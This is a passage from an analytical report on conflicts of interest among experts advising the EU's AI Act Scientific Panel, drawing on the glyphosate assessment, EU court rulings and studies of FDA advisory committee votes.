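Most safeguards miss cultural capture. Declarations of interest list jobs and grants but not admiration for a company, members will not recuse themselves over a view they regard as common sense, and a rule against taking instructions does not apply when nobody has given any. Appointing some members from fields with different standards of proof, such as medicine, aviation safety or the social sciences, can help. A right to publish dissents can also help, because it makes the majority defend its assumptions.

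### Too much to read

A company can also gain influence by sending the regulator more technical material than anyone else can check. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this "information capture". It can happen even when the experts reviewing the material have no ties to the company.

The best recent evidence on AI gives the idea little support, at least for public consultations. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI, using language models to extract and classify the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. Commenters in every group commonly cited their own work, but a small cluster of organisations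 accounted for more than half of these self-citations.

Tran and colleagues limit their conclusion to public comments. They counted the sources commenters cited but did not measure whether those sources changed a rule. They also left out reports attached to comments, where a company would probably put its longest technical material. Public comments also differ greatly from confidential test results because anyone can read and answer them.

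Only a few panel members may read such a file, and for a limited time, so volume could be a greater problem there than in any public consultation. Conflict-of-interest rules cannot help with this, but having staff sort the material in advance would help, as would requiring the provider to summarize its main results and known failures briefly. However, readers short of time may simply adopt the provider's summary.

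### Dependence on company evidence: glyphosate

European regulators faced that accusation over glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. Under EU pesticide law, a company that wants approval for a substance must submit a dossier containing safety studies it has paid for, published research by others, and its own summaries of both. One member state drafts an assessment, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) then organises a review by experts from all member states. Germany drafted the glyphosate assessment, and its Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) covered the health risks. In March 2015, BfR declared that glyphosate did not cause cancer. The same month, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic.

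Several members of the European Parliament later commissioned a comparison of the German report with the application submitted by the Glyphosate Task Force, the companies' consortium. In *Detailed Expert Report on Plagiarism and superordinated Copy Paste*, Weber and Burtscher-Schaden (2019) used software to find matching passages and judged which of them hid their origin. Weber is a plagiarism researcher, while Burtscher-Schaden works for an environmental organisation. Burtscher-Schaden had already attacked the assessment in a book, so he was hardly neutral, but the two published their raw data so others could check it.

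| Part of the German report | Text matching the companies' application | Text classed as plagiarism |
|---|---|---|
| BfR on the companies' own health studies | 81.4% | 0% |
| BfR on published health studies | 72.8% | 50.1% |
| Environment agency on published environmental studies | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The highest figure is the least troubling, because BfR had announced that it would reproduce the companies' summaries of their own studies, and it added its comments in italics. It gave no such notice in the chapters on published research. Those chapters rated 58 studies for reliability, and BfR copied every rating word for word from the application. As a result, it did not accept a single published study as relevant or reliable. Even the passage explaining how BfR had assessed the literature came largely from the companies.

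BfR rejected the accusation in September 2017, when newspapers across the EU reported it. BfR replied in *Glyphosate assessment* (2017) that authorities everywhere reuse passages from an application after critical review, and that it had no reason to rewrite a correct summary. It said it had reviewed the original studies and deleted many statements it found wrong or unsound. EFSA (2017) called such copying normal and necessary, because the law makes the company's dossier the starting point. It added that more than 70 experts from public bodies had reviewed the German draft.

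This is a good defence of copying a description of how many mice a laboratory used, but a much weaker defence of copying the ratings, because the public needs an independent authority to judge for itself which studies to trust. BfR may have checked each rating and agreed with it, but a reader cannot tell whether it did. The system also allowed BfR to avoid the copying, since the German Environment Agency worked from the same consortium's application, devised its own rating scale and copied almost nothing.

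According to Weber and Burtscher-Schaden, BfR at first missed seven of eight significant tumour increases in the companies' mouse studies because it relied on the applicants' calculations. It found them when it later redid the statistics. BfR still kept to its conclusion, and says that this later analysis, rather than the disputed report, was the main basis for the EU's judgement on cancer.

Company influence had also reached the published literature. Court documents released in 2017 included an email in which a Monsanto employee proposed that the company write a paper for outside scientists to edit and sign, as it had done with a review in 2000. That review found that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. EFSA said in a June 2017 statement that its conclusions would stand even if Monsanto had ghostwritten the two reviews in question. The journal retracted the 2000 review only in late 2025,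 after two researchers complained, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, says that the paper's acknowledgements properly disclosed Monsanto's role. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, the toxicologists Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues call for the journal to reverse its decision.

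By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is strong evidence of dependence but does not prove capture. The law called for an independent and transparent assessment, and BfR's treatment of the published studies fell short of that. Whether the conclusion was wrong is still disputed. For the next renewal, four countries drafted the assessment together, according to Agence Europe's *EFSA and ECHA launch a public consultation on scientific assessment*. EFSA's *Glyphosate* reports that the review found no critical areas of concern but did find gaps in the data. As for intent, the ghostwriting was deliberate, but the law required the companies to submit their summaries, and BfR decided to copy them.

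The AI Office is in a similar position, since Article 55 makes providers evaluate their own models. But the Commission can test a model itself and appoint panel members to do it, whereas pesticide authorities, as BfR noted, do not run their own experiments. Testing takes time and skilled people, so the panel will often have to work from a provider's account. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden recommend that authorities mark all text taken from an applicant, even where they fully agree with it. The panel could do the same in its opinions, and its members could write down their own rating of a safety test before reading the company's.

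## Which ties to AI companies count as conflicts of interest

The EU bars panel members from currently working for AI providers and from having some kinds of contracts with them. Members must also declare a much wider range of interests, which officials assess one by one. Because the ban is narrow, the panel's independence depends heavily on how strictly officials assess these declarations.

### The ban on jobs and contracts

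Article 10 of the European Commission's regulation on the panel requires each member to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. Throughout the two-year term, the member must be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship with such a provider", with the qualifier "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

Without the qualifier, the ban would be far too broad. It would cover a researcher who pays for ChatGPT, because she has a contract with OpenAI, though nobody would call her biased for that reason. The regulation doesn't list which contracts are harmless, so officials have to judge whether a paid lecture or a confidentiality agreement could affect a member's advice.

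It is also unclear whether the qualifier applies to jobs. Under the AI Act, a public body that releases a model under its own name, even for free, can be a provider. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released an open language model called Apertus in 2025, so their professors may count as employees of a provider. If the qualifier covers only contracts, Article 10 would bar them all, although working at a university with a small open model gives them little reason to be lenient with Google. It makes more sense to apply the qualifier to jobs as well.

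The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), which invited applications, was stricter than the regulation. It barred candidates from having any contract with a provider, either when they applied or during their term. Taken literally, this excludes anyone with a paid chatbot account. The regulation is the binding law and takes precedence, but the notice may have deterred candidates whose contracts were trivial.

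Neither text bars people from the panel because of a past job. Someone who left a provider the week before applying could join, although they would have to declare the job. The regulation also doesn't stop members from joining a provider the day after their term ends. Former members must keep what they learned confidential, but the prospect of a well-paid job could influence their advice while they are still on the panel.

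### How the ban became narrower

The Commission's 2024 draft, as quoted in ICCL's submission, went further: it barred experts from having "financial or other interests" in a provider and made "absence of conflict of interest" a condition of selection. A former employee who had kept shares in the provider would have been ineligible.

Kris Shrishak of ICCL welcomed the draft's condition that selected candidates have no conflicts of interest, but noticed that another passage contradicted it. Under that passage, those assigning tasks were also to take "possible conflicts of interests" into account, even though the selection would already have excluded everyone who had one. He asked the Commission to amend the passage and to state that a conflict makes a candidate ineligible. The Commission instead resolved the contradiction by keeping the passage and dropping the absence of conflicts as a condition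 of selection.

LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), a legal news summary, described the final text as a focused requirement of independence from providers rather than a blanket prohibition. It noted that the text does not expressly treat work for rights holders or think tanks as compromising. A member could therefore advise a publisher that is suing an AI company over copyright and still satisfy Article 10.

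The change has some merit. "Other interests" is open-ended, and a strict official could have applied it to a professor whose former students work at Google. The Act requires independence only from providers, and Article 68(4) requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent potential conflicts of interest", which suggests lawmakers expected some conflicts to remain. But the Commission could have dropped "other interests" and kept "financial". By dropping both, it left shareholdings to officials' discretion.

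### What members have to declare

The declaration form is much broader than the ban. According to the European Commission's call, it covers ties to businesses, non-profit organisations and public bodies that have a stake in the panel's work.

| Subject | Period | What the candidate declares |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Past five years | Jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and legal representation |
| Decision-making and advisory roles | Past five years | A part in an organisation's internal decisions, or in a scientific advisory body with a vote on its outputs |
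| Research support | Past five years | Grants, sponsorships, fellowships and non-monetary support, to the candidate or to their research entity |
| Investments | Current | More than €10,000 in one entity, or at least 5% of its votes |
| Intellectual property | Current | Patents, copyrights and other rights that the panel's work might affect |
| Public positions | Past five years for testimony | Expert opinions or testimony for an organisation in a regulatory, legislative or court process, and posts in which the candidate represented interests or defended an opinion |
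| Family | No set period | Relevant interests of a spouse or registered partner, children and parents |
| Other | No set period | Anything else that others could see as undermining independence |

Candidates declare on their honour that the form is complete, and the Commission rejects an application if details are missing. Officials also compare the answers with public information such as the candidate's publications. Members must file a new form when their circumstances change. This includes upcoming activities, so a member who accepts a job offer should declare it before the job starts.

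The form is weakest on amounts. Candidates give the dates, the funder's name and a description of the support, but they don't have to give its value, so a €2,000 travel grant and a €2 million laboratory budget may look much the same. The investment threshold applies to each company separately, so a candidate with €9,000 in each of five AI companies can answer "no" while holding €45,000 in the industry. A candidate who sold a large stake the previous month can also answer "no".

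The definition of family leaves out siblings and unmarried partners without a registered partnership. Researchers in a small field often live with other researchers, so the definition could exclude some of the closest ties. The last question should cover these ties, but only if the candidate thinks the relationship matters.

### What officials can do with a declared interest

The form defines a conflict as an interest that may compromise a person's capacity to advise independently and in the public interest, or that others may reasonably perceive as doing so. The European Commission uses the same definition in its *Standard declaration of interests (DOI) form* for the working groups of its health, consumer safety and environment committees, so the definition is not specific to AI.

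Declaring an interest does not automatically disqualify a candidate or limit their role, according to the guidance attached to the European Commission's call. Officials review each declared interest and decide whether it amounts to a conflict for the work in question. If it does, they can refuse to appoint the candidate or appoint them with restrictions. They may bar the member from certain meetings, from drafting certain opinions, or from taking part in a discussion or vote.

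The secretariat handles conflicts that arise later. Staff of the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, run it together. The Commission must also consider possible conflicts when it assigns tasks. The AI Office may dismiss a member who breaks the independence rules but does not have to.

The European Commission publishes all 60 members' declarations with their biographies, and any claim about a particular member's ties should be based on these declarations. Its page on the panel does not state which declared interests officials treated as conflicts, or whether any member serves under restrictions, so readers who find a company's name in a declaration cannot tell from that page whether the member stands aside from the company's cases. The UN's AI panel gave readers less information. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker,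 Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted that the panel's report came without declarations of individual members' interests, though they stressed that this is not evidence of capture.

Critics and officials can disagree about whether a declared interest is a conflict. PAN Europe, a group that campaigns against pesticides, complained to the EU's research commissioner about toxicologist Alan Boobis's role in a scientific project. According to the reply PAN Europe quoted, Boobis had declared his interests beforehand and the Commission had found no conflict. A short explanation of why an interest was not a conflict would make such disputes easier to settle.

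### Ties that pass the ban

Several kinds of adviser who are common in AI would satisfy Article 10 and still raise serious doubts.

An organisation that tests models by agreement with the developers usually signs the contract itself, so its employees have no contract with a developer. Article 10 concerns the expert's own jobs and contracts, so on a literal reading an employee passes even if her employer couldn't survive without the developer's cooperation. She may fail if she has signed a personal confidentiality agreement, as testers sometimes must before they can see an unreleased model, because that agreement is a contract with a provider. It could affect her independence if it stops her from telling the panel what she found. Even without such an agreement, she should stand aside when the panel discusses a model that her employer tested, since she would be judging her colleagues' work.

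Equity is more troubling. Article 10 does not mention shares, and a former employee who still holds shares in a provider no longer counts as an employee. She must declare a holding above €10,000, and officials can then restrict her role. But standing aside from that company's cases does not remove the problem, because the value of her shares also depends on what happens to its competitors. She could gain if the Commission took a rival's model off the EU market. She may also be unable to sell her shares, since selling shares in a private company often requires the company's permission.

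Shares can also come with contracts. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and they risked losing their vested equity if they refused. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. A former employee still bound by such an agreement has a contract that plainly could affect her advice, so Article 10 should exclude her even if she left years ago. For shareholders without such an agreement, the best solution is to require them to sell their shares before appointment, and to exclude those who can't.

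A professor whose laboratory receives company grants will normally pass too, because the university signs the contract. The professor must declare the grants and any free computing time, which counts as non-monetary support. Candidates must also declare support to "the research entity to which you belong". If that means the whole university, almost everyone at a large technical university will have to answer "yes", which will tell officials little. Officials need to know how much of the professor's own research would stop if the company withdrew. A laboratory whose doctoral students all rely on one company's computing credits depends on that company far more than a laboratory that could move to a public computer within a month.

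The last case does not directly involve an AI company. Philanthropies pay for much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI, and some of them have firm views on how dangerous AI is. An expert who depends on such a grant for her income is still independent of providers under Article 10, but she should declare the grant on the form. Her opinion about AI risk is not in itself a conflict, since every qualified expert has one. It becomes a concern when she could lose her funding by changing her mind.

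A donor who funds research may also have invested in an AI company. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor who funds research on AI risk, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. A grant from such a donor can be an indirect tie to the company, and a form that lists only the foundation's name would not reveal it. Officials should ask who funds any foundation that pays for a large part of a candidate's work.

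### Stricter rules for people who test models

Panel members who evaluate a model for the Commission face a further check. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) governs these evaluations. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026). The Commission can appoint panel members without the call for applications it normally has to hold.

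When the Commission assesses an evaluator's independence, it must consider any shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources, as well as earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission. It must also consider contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. If a panel member finished a paid testing job for Anthropic four months ago, Article 10 would not bar her from the panel, but the Commission would have to consider the contract before appointing her to evaluate a model, even one made by Google.

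Providers can object to an evaluator of their own model, but the regulation on the panel gives them no such right against panel members. The Commission may end the evaluator's appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the evaluator does not meet the criteria. This standard is much harder to meet than the one EU courts apply when they review a decision for bias. A court could therefore annul a decision because of an evaluator whom the Commission kept despite the provider's objection.

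The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI and co-founded by Tallinn, criticised the draft of these rules. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) argued that the focus on contracts missed research funding, access to computing, advisory boards and institutional dependence. It also objected that officials only had to take the criteria into account and that evaluators did not have to declare conflicts. The final text requires evaluators to declare conflicts on the same terms as the panel, but officials still only have to take the criteria into account.

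The AI Office is developing a more precise way to assess the outside testers that providers themselves hire. It held a workshop with experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026 and published its report on 21 October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the aim as a system that scores evaluators on their qualifications and independence. An independent evaluator should be free of the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants suggested clarifying the scoring and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office calls the report its current view, which may change as the field develops.

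The scoring system does not apply to the panel. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) explicitly excluded the panel and the Commission's own evaluators from the workshop. But officials could use the scores when a panel member works for a testing organisation. If the AI Office rates that organisation as financially dependent on a provider, the office could hardly treat the organisation's employee as fully independent of that provider. The scores would also measure degrees of dependence, which the declaration form does not. However, testing organisations may have helped design the scale on which the AI Office will later score them.

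### How food and medicines agencies draw the line

Older regulators have more detailed conflict-of-interest rules. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses drugs for the EU, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks in food, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does both in the United States. They combine cooling-off periods, funding limits and waivers in quite different ways.

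| Body | Past work for companies | Research funding | Use of experts with a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | No cooling-off period; five years of ties to declare | Must be declared; no limit | Officials can appoint them with restrictions |
| EMA | Three years for employment; consultancy and advisory roles also covered | Treats grants to an expert's institution as an indirect interest | Can hear them as witnesses, without a part in the conclusions |
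| EFSA | Two years under its 2017 policy; five years of ties to declare | 2017 policy: company money at most 25% of the research budget the expert manages | Can hear them, without a part in drafting or voting |
| FDA | No fixed ban; officials look back one year for apparent bias | Current company funding can count as a financial interest; no percentage limit | Can grant a waiver if the need for the expert outweighs the conflict |

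The Future of Life Institute notes that EMA's cooling-off rules apply to consultancy and strategic advice even without a contract or payment. They cover lectures organised by companies and membership of steering committees, for example. A similar rule for AI would probably cover a researcher who sits unpaid on a provider's safety advisory board. Under Article 10, her role counts as a conflict of interest only if she has signed a contract.

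EFSA revised its policy in 2024, but the 25 percent limit from 2017 is still a useful model because it measures dependence. The limit would be hard to apply to computing credits because the result depends on how the credits are valued. Suppose a laboratory has €300,000 in public grants and a company gives it credits with a list price of €200,000. At list price, the company provides 40 percent of the laboratory's resources, which is above the limit. If the credits cost the company only €50,000 to provide, valuing them at that cost reduces its share to 14 percent. A limit for AI should use the list price, since that is closer to what the laboratory would have to pay elsewhere.

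A criminal law on conflicts of interest forbids FDA committee members to take part in matters that affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse, an employer or a company with which they are negotiating a job. A separate rule exempts shareholdings of up to $15,000 in a company directly involved. Officials can waive the ban for a member, but they have to publish the waiver and their reasons before the meeting. The EU's panel could copy this waiver process fairly easily, because its officials already make the same judgement when they let a member with a conflict take part.

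Drug regulators have more experts to choose from than AI regulators do. Tens of thousands of doctors can read a drug trial, but far fewer people have tested a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. A three-year ban that is workable in medicine might exclude much of the AI field, including people who left a company because they disagreed with it.

### How a provider could use a conflict in court

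Conflicts also put the Commission's decisions at legal risk. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to have their affairs handled impartially by the EU institutions. The courts distinguish between subjective impartiality, which means that nobody involved is actually biased, and objective impartiality, which means that the procedure offers enough guarantees to rule out any legitimate doubt about bias. A company that relies on objective impartiality does not have to prove that an expert acted unfairly.

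The Court of Justice applied this standard to outside experts in *D&A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (C-291/22 P). EMA's committee had advised against authorising a French company's medicine for alcohol dependence, and the company asked for a re-examination. The agency then consulted a group of experts, one of whom had ties to a rival product. The Commission refused the authorisation in 2020, and the Court annulled the refusal in March 2024, partly because of this expert's ties. It reasoned that experts who deliberate in private can influence one another, so a single conflict can compromise the procedure. ICCL cited the judgment in its 2024 letter and warned that AI providers would win similar cases if the panel was not objectively impartial.

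*Pharma Mar* (C-6/21 P) limits when a commercial tie in one part of an institution counts against everyone who works there. The General Court had annulled the Commission's 2018 refusal to authorise a cancer drug because experts consulted by the European Medicines Agency worked at a university hospital. It treated the hospital as a pharmaceutical company because the hospital had a centre that developed cell therapies. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that one such centre does not make the whole hospital a pharmaceutical company, and sent the case back. The same reasoning would help a law professor whose university has a company-funded AI laboratory elsewhere on campus.

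Pharma Mar announced in July 2024 that the Commission had withdrawn its refusal in light of *D&A Pharma* and would have the drug assessed again. The Commission reopened a six-year-old decision without a final court order to do so, which suggests that it takes that judgment seriously.

An expert's earlier position can also create legitimate doubt about their impartiality. In *August Wolff* (C-680/16 P), the Court annulled restrictions on a hormone cream in 2019 because the lead rapporteur worked for the German medicines authority, which had already ruled against the product and was in litigation with its manufacturer. Merely holding a view on AI risk is very different, but a panel member who had publicly demanded the withdrawal of a particular model would be in a much more similar position to the rapporteur and should not lead the panel's work on that model.

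A provider that is fined or ordered to restrict its model can ask the General Court to annul the decision. Its lawyers would search the declarations of every panel member who worked on the case. If they found that the rapporteur owned shares in the provider's main competitor, they would argue that this raises a legitimate doubt about the advice, and that the Commission relied on the advice when it chose the measure.

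The Commission would have a good reply in that the panel only advises, and the Commission's own officials may have checked the evidence independently. The strength of that reply depends on the case file. Another good reply is that an alert needs 31 votes, so one member cannot carry it alone. After *D&A Pharma*, this is weaker than it looks, at least if the member took part in the discussion. A conflicted rapporteur who proposed the measures would weaken the Commission's position much more than a conflicted member who voted for an alert a year earlier.

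The provider would have trouble finding out what the member did, because the European Commission's 2026 regulation excludes the panel's internal documents from the provider's right to see the file. But this secrecy can't help the Commission much, since a provider only has to establish a legitimate doubt.

If the provider wins, the Commission can repeat the tainted step with other experts and reach the same decision. But *D&A Pharma* took almost four years from refusal to judgment, and companies replace frontier models much faster, so hardly anyone might still be using the model by the time the Commission had a valid decision.

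Providers will object to members who are hostile to them or close to a rival, and may sue, but they will not object to a member who is too friendly. Commission officials who think mainly about court cases will therefore be strict about hostility and ties to rivals, but may neglect friendly ties to the provider, which are more likely to lead to regulatory capture.

### Excluding experts with conflicts or managing them

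ICCL's call to exclude everyone with a conflict depends on the premises that officials cannot manage a conflict once it exists and that the EU can find enough good experts without one.

The first premise is too general, because officials can manage a tie to a single company by keeping the member away from that company's cases. That does not work for shares, whose value depends on the whole market, or for a laboratory's dependence on the AI industry. Studies of drug committees bear on how far such ties alter advice. The EU's chief scientific advisers take the opposite view to ICCL. In an opinion on pesticides, quoted in PAN Europe's complaint, they stressed the importance of using expertise "while appropriately managing any interests they may have".

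It is uncertain whether enough qualified experts are free of ties to AI companies. ICCL points out that the EU and its member states already fund the best academics, and the reported 1,000 applications for 60 places also suggest that there are enough. But nobody has published how many applicants were both free of ties and able to judge a frontier model. ICCL's own letter quotes Jonathan Kanter, then head of antitrust at the US Department of Justice, as saying that in several fields it is "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert". If he is right about AI, a strict rule could leave seats empty or fill them with people who know little about frontier models.

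In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Kai Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, argues that the best people for the panel often have ties to industry through research grants, testing contracts or policy work. He does not see this as a problem if a decent number of members have no such ties and the panel "is impartial as a group". He particularly wants people who have tested models while working outside the leading companies, and warns against a panel of generalists far from current research.

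Many of the best experts probably have ties to AI companies, but this only justifies accepting ties that come with useful knowledge. An expert who has tested a company's models under contract knows things that an outsider does not. She learns nothing about the models from owning the company's shares, so the panel loses no expertise by making her sell them. It also loses none by making her end a current consulting contract, since she would keep what she has learned.

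A more serious flaw in Zenner's idea of balance is that ties to industry do not cancel each other out as opposing political views might, because members with grants from different companies may all prefer weak rules. Much of the panel's work falls to a rapporteur and two contributors. If two of these three have ties to the company concerned, it hardly matters that most of the other 57 members do not. Balance across the panel also will not satisfy a court that asks whether one expert's position raises a legitimate doubt.

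The Future of Life Institute proposes a compromise for evaluators that would also suit the panel. Evaluators could have no current ties to any provider, including grants and computing access. But until August 2028, past ties would not count against them, so that people could leave industry while experts are scarce. After that date, any tie in the previous 12 months that created a conflict with a provider would automatically exclude them. Officials would also consider ties from the two years before those 12 months, but only to the provider whose model is under evaluation. After serving as evaluators, people would have to wait 12 months before joining a provider.

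The transitional period is the riskiest part of this plan because people can join the institute straight from AI companies just as the Commission is bringing its first cases and setting precedents. A former OpenAI employee could evaluate an OpenAI model within a month of leaving the company. The institute could fix this by admitting such people immediately but barring them from working on their former employer's models for a year or two.

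The European Commission can already do something similar for the panel without changing the law. Under Article 7 of its regulation on the panel, the Commission must consider possible conflicts when it assigns tasks, so it could reserve the posts of rapporteur and contributor for members with no recent tie to the company concerned or its main rivals. Each task needs only three such members, and finding them is far easier than finding 60 experts who have never had any connection to the industry.

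## Whether financial ties change the advice experts give

A panel loses knowledge and votes when it keeps experts away from cases in which they have an interest. That loss is justified only if such interests change what experts advise. Nobody seems to have tested this for advisers on AI. The best evidence comes from the FDA's drug committees, whose members declare their interests and then vote in public.

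In one notorious vote in February 2005, 32 advisers considered whether the heart risks of three painkillers, Celebrex, Bextra and Vioxx, were too great for patients to keep using them. Ten of the advisers had been paid consultants for the drugs' makers. These ten voted 9 to 1 for Bextra and 9 to 1 for Vioxx, according to CJR's *Science in the public or self* (2005), which drew on reporting by the New York Times. Both drugs narrowly won, but without the ten consultants the panel would have voted 12 to 8 to withdraw Bextra and 14 to 8 against Vioxx. Two months later, the FDA asked Pfizer to take Bextra off the market anyway.

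Consulting fees may have won those two votes, but a drug's maker is also likely to hire doctors who have prescribed the drug for years and think well of it. Researchers can't tell from one meeting which explanation is right, so they have studied hundreds.

### Votes on drug committees

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, reviewed the transcripts of 221 FDA drug committee meetings between 2001 and 2004. At least one adviser declared a conflict at 73 percent of the meetings, but advisers recused themselves in only about 1 percent of attendances.

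Only 76 meetings had a suitable yes-or-no vote on a specific product, and 34 of those votes were unanimous. In the split votes, the researchers compared advisers who were judging the same drug at the same meeting. Advisers with any conflict were 10 percent more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues without one (relative risk 1.10, 95 percent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). So if 50 of 100 advisers without conflicts backed a drug, about 55 of 100 with conflicts would.

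Oddly, this effect came from ties to competitors, which would normally lose if the drug succeeded. The relative risk for those ties was 1.20. For ties to the drug's own maker, the estimate was 0.74, but we can conclude almost nothing from it because it was based on only 11 meetings and the interval ran from 0.39 to 1.39. Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have screened out the worst ties to the maker, or that advisers who work for any drug company may tend to view the whole industry favourably.

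Excluding the votes of advisers with conflicts made the result less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but did not change the outcome of any meeting. The difference is less striking than it looks, because up to half of the votes were unanimously in favour, and removing anyone from such a vote shrinks the margin.

Lurie and his colleagues called the association weak. He had no obvious reason to play it down, because he worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over its disclosure practices. In testimony for another consumer group, CSPI (2024), he called the association "small". In a 2009 study for the FDA, the consultancy ERG examined votes from 2001 to 2008 and found no statistically significant relationship.

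The largest study, Pham-Kanter (2014), *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, came five years later. Pham-Kanter collected 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. She separated advisers with ties only to the sponsor (the company seeking approval) from those with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. She reports her results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1.49 means that the odds of a favourable vote (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) are 1.49 times as high as for an adviser with no ties.

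Advisers with ties only to the sponsor had a statistically significant odds ratio of 1.49. Advisers with ties on both sides had an odds ratio of 1.16, which was not statistically significant. Advisers who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had an odds ratio of 4.97.

*FDA advisory panels* (2014), a commentary by the American advocacy group ACSH, reports that advisers voted favourably about 52 percent of the time. If that is the rate for advisers without ties, the odds ratios imply rates of about 62 percent for those tied only to the sponsor, 56 percent for those with ties on both sides and 84 percent for those on the sponsor's advisory board. ACSH mistakenly gave the 84 percent figure for everyone with ties to a single company. AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened* reports that Kanter herself put the overall effect at 10 percentage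 points and applied the jump from 50 to 85 percent only to advisory-board and ownership ties.

The type of tie therefore seems to matter far more than whether an adviser has one. The Milbank Memorial Fund's press release *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) lists ownership, advisory or steering roles and paid speaking for the sponsor alone as ties associated with favourable votes. It does not include consulting, the most common tie, in that list. The release also does not list advisory boards among the most common conflicts, so the very large figure for them probably rests on few people and could be very inaccurate.

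This also helps explain why other researchers found so little evidence of an effect. If only some ties are associated with favourable votes, a study that groups all ties together will dilute the effect, and a small study may miss it.

More recently, the FDA's cancer committee reviewed whether three immunotherapies should keep some of their approved uses. Members with conflict-of-interest waivers voted for the drugs more than three-quarters of the time, compared with two-thirds for other members, according to Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial*. Without the members who had waivers, one of the six votes would have gone the other way.

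### The pooled evidence

*Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) reviewed research from across medicine for Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews. The BMJ version, *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, pooled 21 studies and found that documents by authors with financial conflicts were about a quarter more likely to recommend a drug or device (relative risk 1.26, interval 1.09 to 1.44).

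The separate results are less certain. For clinical guidelines the relative risk was also 1.26, but the interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69. For advisory committee reports it was 1.20, with an interval of 0.99 to 1.45. Both intervals include 1, the value that means no difference. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, written by critics of many guidelines, therefore treats the influence of conflicts on recommendations as uncertain.

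The main problem with these figures is confounding. Experts with and without conflicts of interest differ in other ways too, and statistics such as I-squared can't correct for that. Nejstgaard and colleagues stress this problem. The committee result probably draws on the same FDA votes that Lurie and Pham-Kanter studied, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Still, nearly every estimate points in the same direction and most are similar in size, so the most reasonable reading is a moderate association between financial ties and favourable advice.

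### From one vote to a majority

A seemingly modest shift from 52 to 62 percent could change a committee's decision if enough members have financial ties and the vote is close.

The figures below are illustrative and use Pham-Kanter's odds ratios. They assume a 12-member committee that needs seven votes for a favourable majority and whose members vote independently. Members without ties vote favourably 52 percent of the time, members with any sponsor-only tie 62 percent, and members on the sponsor's advisory board 84 percent.

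| Members tied only to the sponsor | Chance of a favourable majority, any tie | Chance of a favourable majority, advisory-board ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 44% |
| 3 | 51% | 67% |
| 6 | 58% | 87% |

The chance of a majority when no members have financial ties is below half because a 6–6 split doesn't count as a majority. Three members with ordinary ties raise the chance by seven percentage points. Three members from the sponsor's advisory board raise it by 23 points, which is more than six members with ordinary ties do.

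Most real committees would be near the top of the table. At the median meeting, 13 percent of those present reported a conflict, or one or two people out of 12, and some of their ties were to competitors.

The assumption that members vote independently of one another is false. If each vote were a separate coin toss, all 12 members would agree less than once in a thousand meetings, but almost half of the votes in Lurie's sample were unanimous. Members hear the same evidence and usually reach the same view. When they do, a few members with financial ties cannot change the outcome for the drug. The risk is in close votes, for which the table is a fair guide.

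It leaves out any influence that members with financial ties have on their colleagues. Lurie and colleagues checked whether committees with a larger share of such members voted more favourably overall. They found no relationship, though with 76 meetings they could easily have missed one.

On the EU's Scientific Panel, where an alert probably needs 31 of all 60 members, a lenient member could simply not answer the email.

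### Payments that come after the vote

These studies count ties that advisers had already declared, but a company can also pay an adviser later. The journalist Charles Piller, writing for *Science*, used a federal database of payments to doctors to look up 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs approved between 2008 and 2014.

*Hidden Conflicts?* (Piller, 2018) examined later payments to 107 advisers from the makers of the drugs they had voted on or from competing firms. Of the 107, 41 received nothing, 26 received up to $10,000, and 40 received more than $10,000, including seven who received more than $1 million. The money covered travel, consulting and research.

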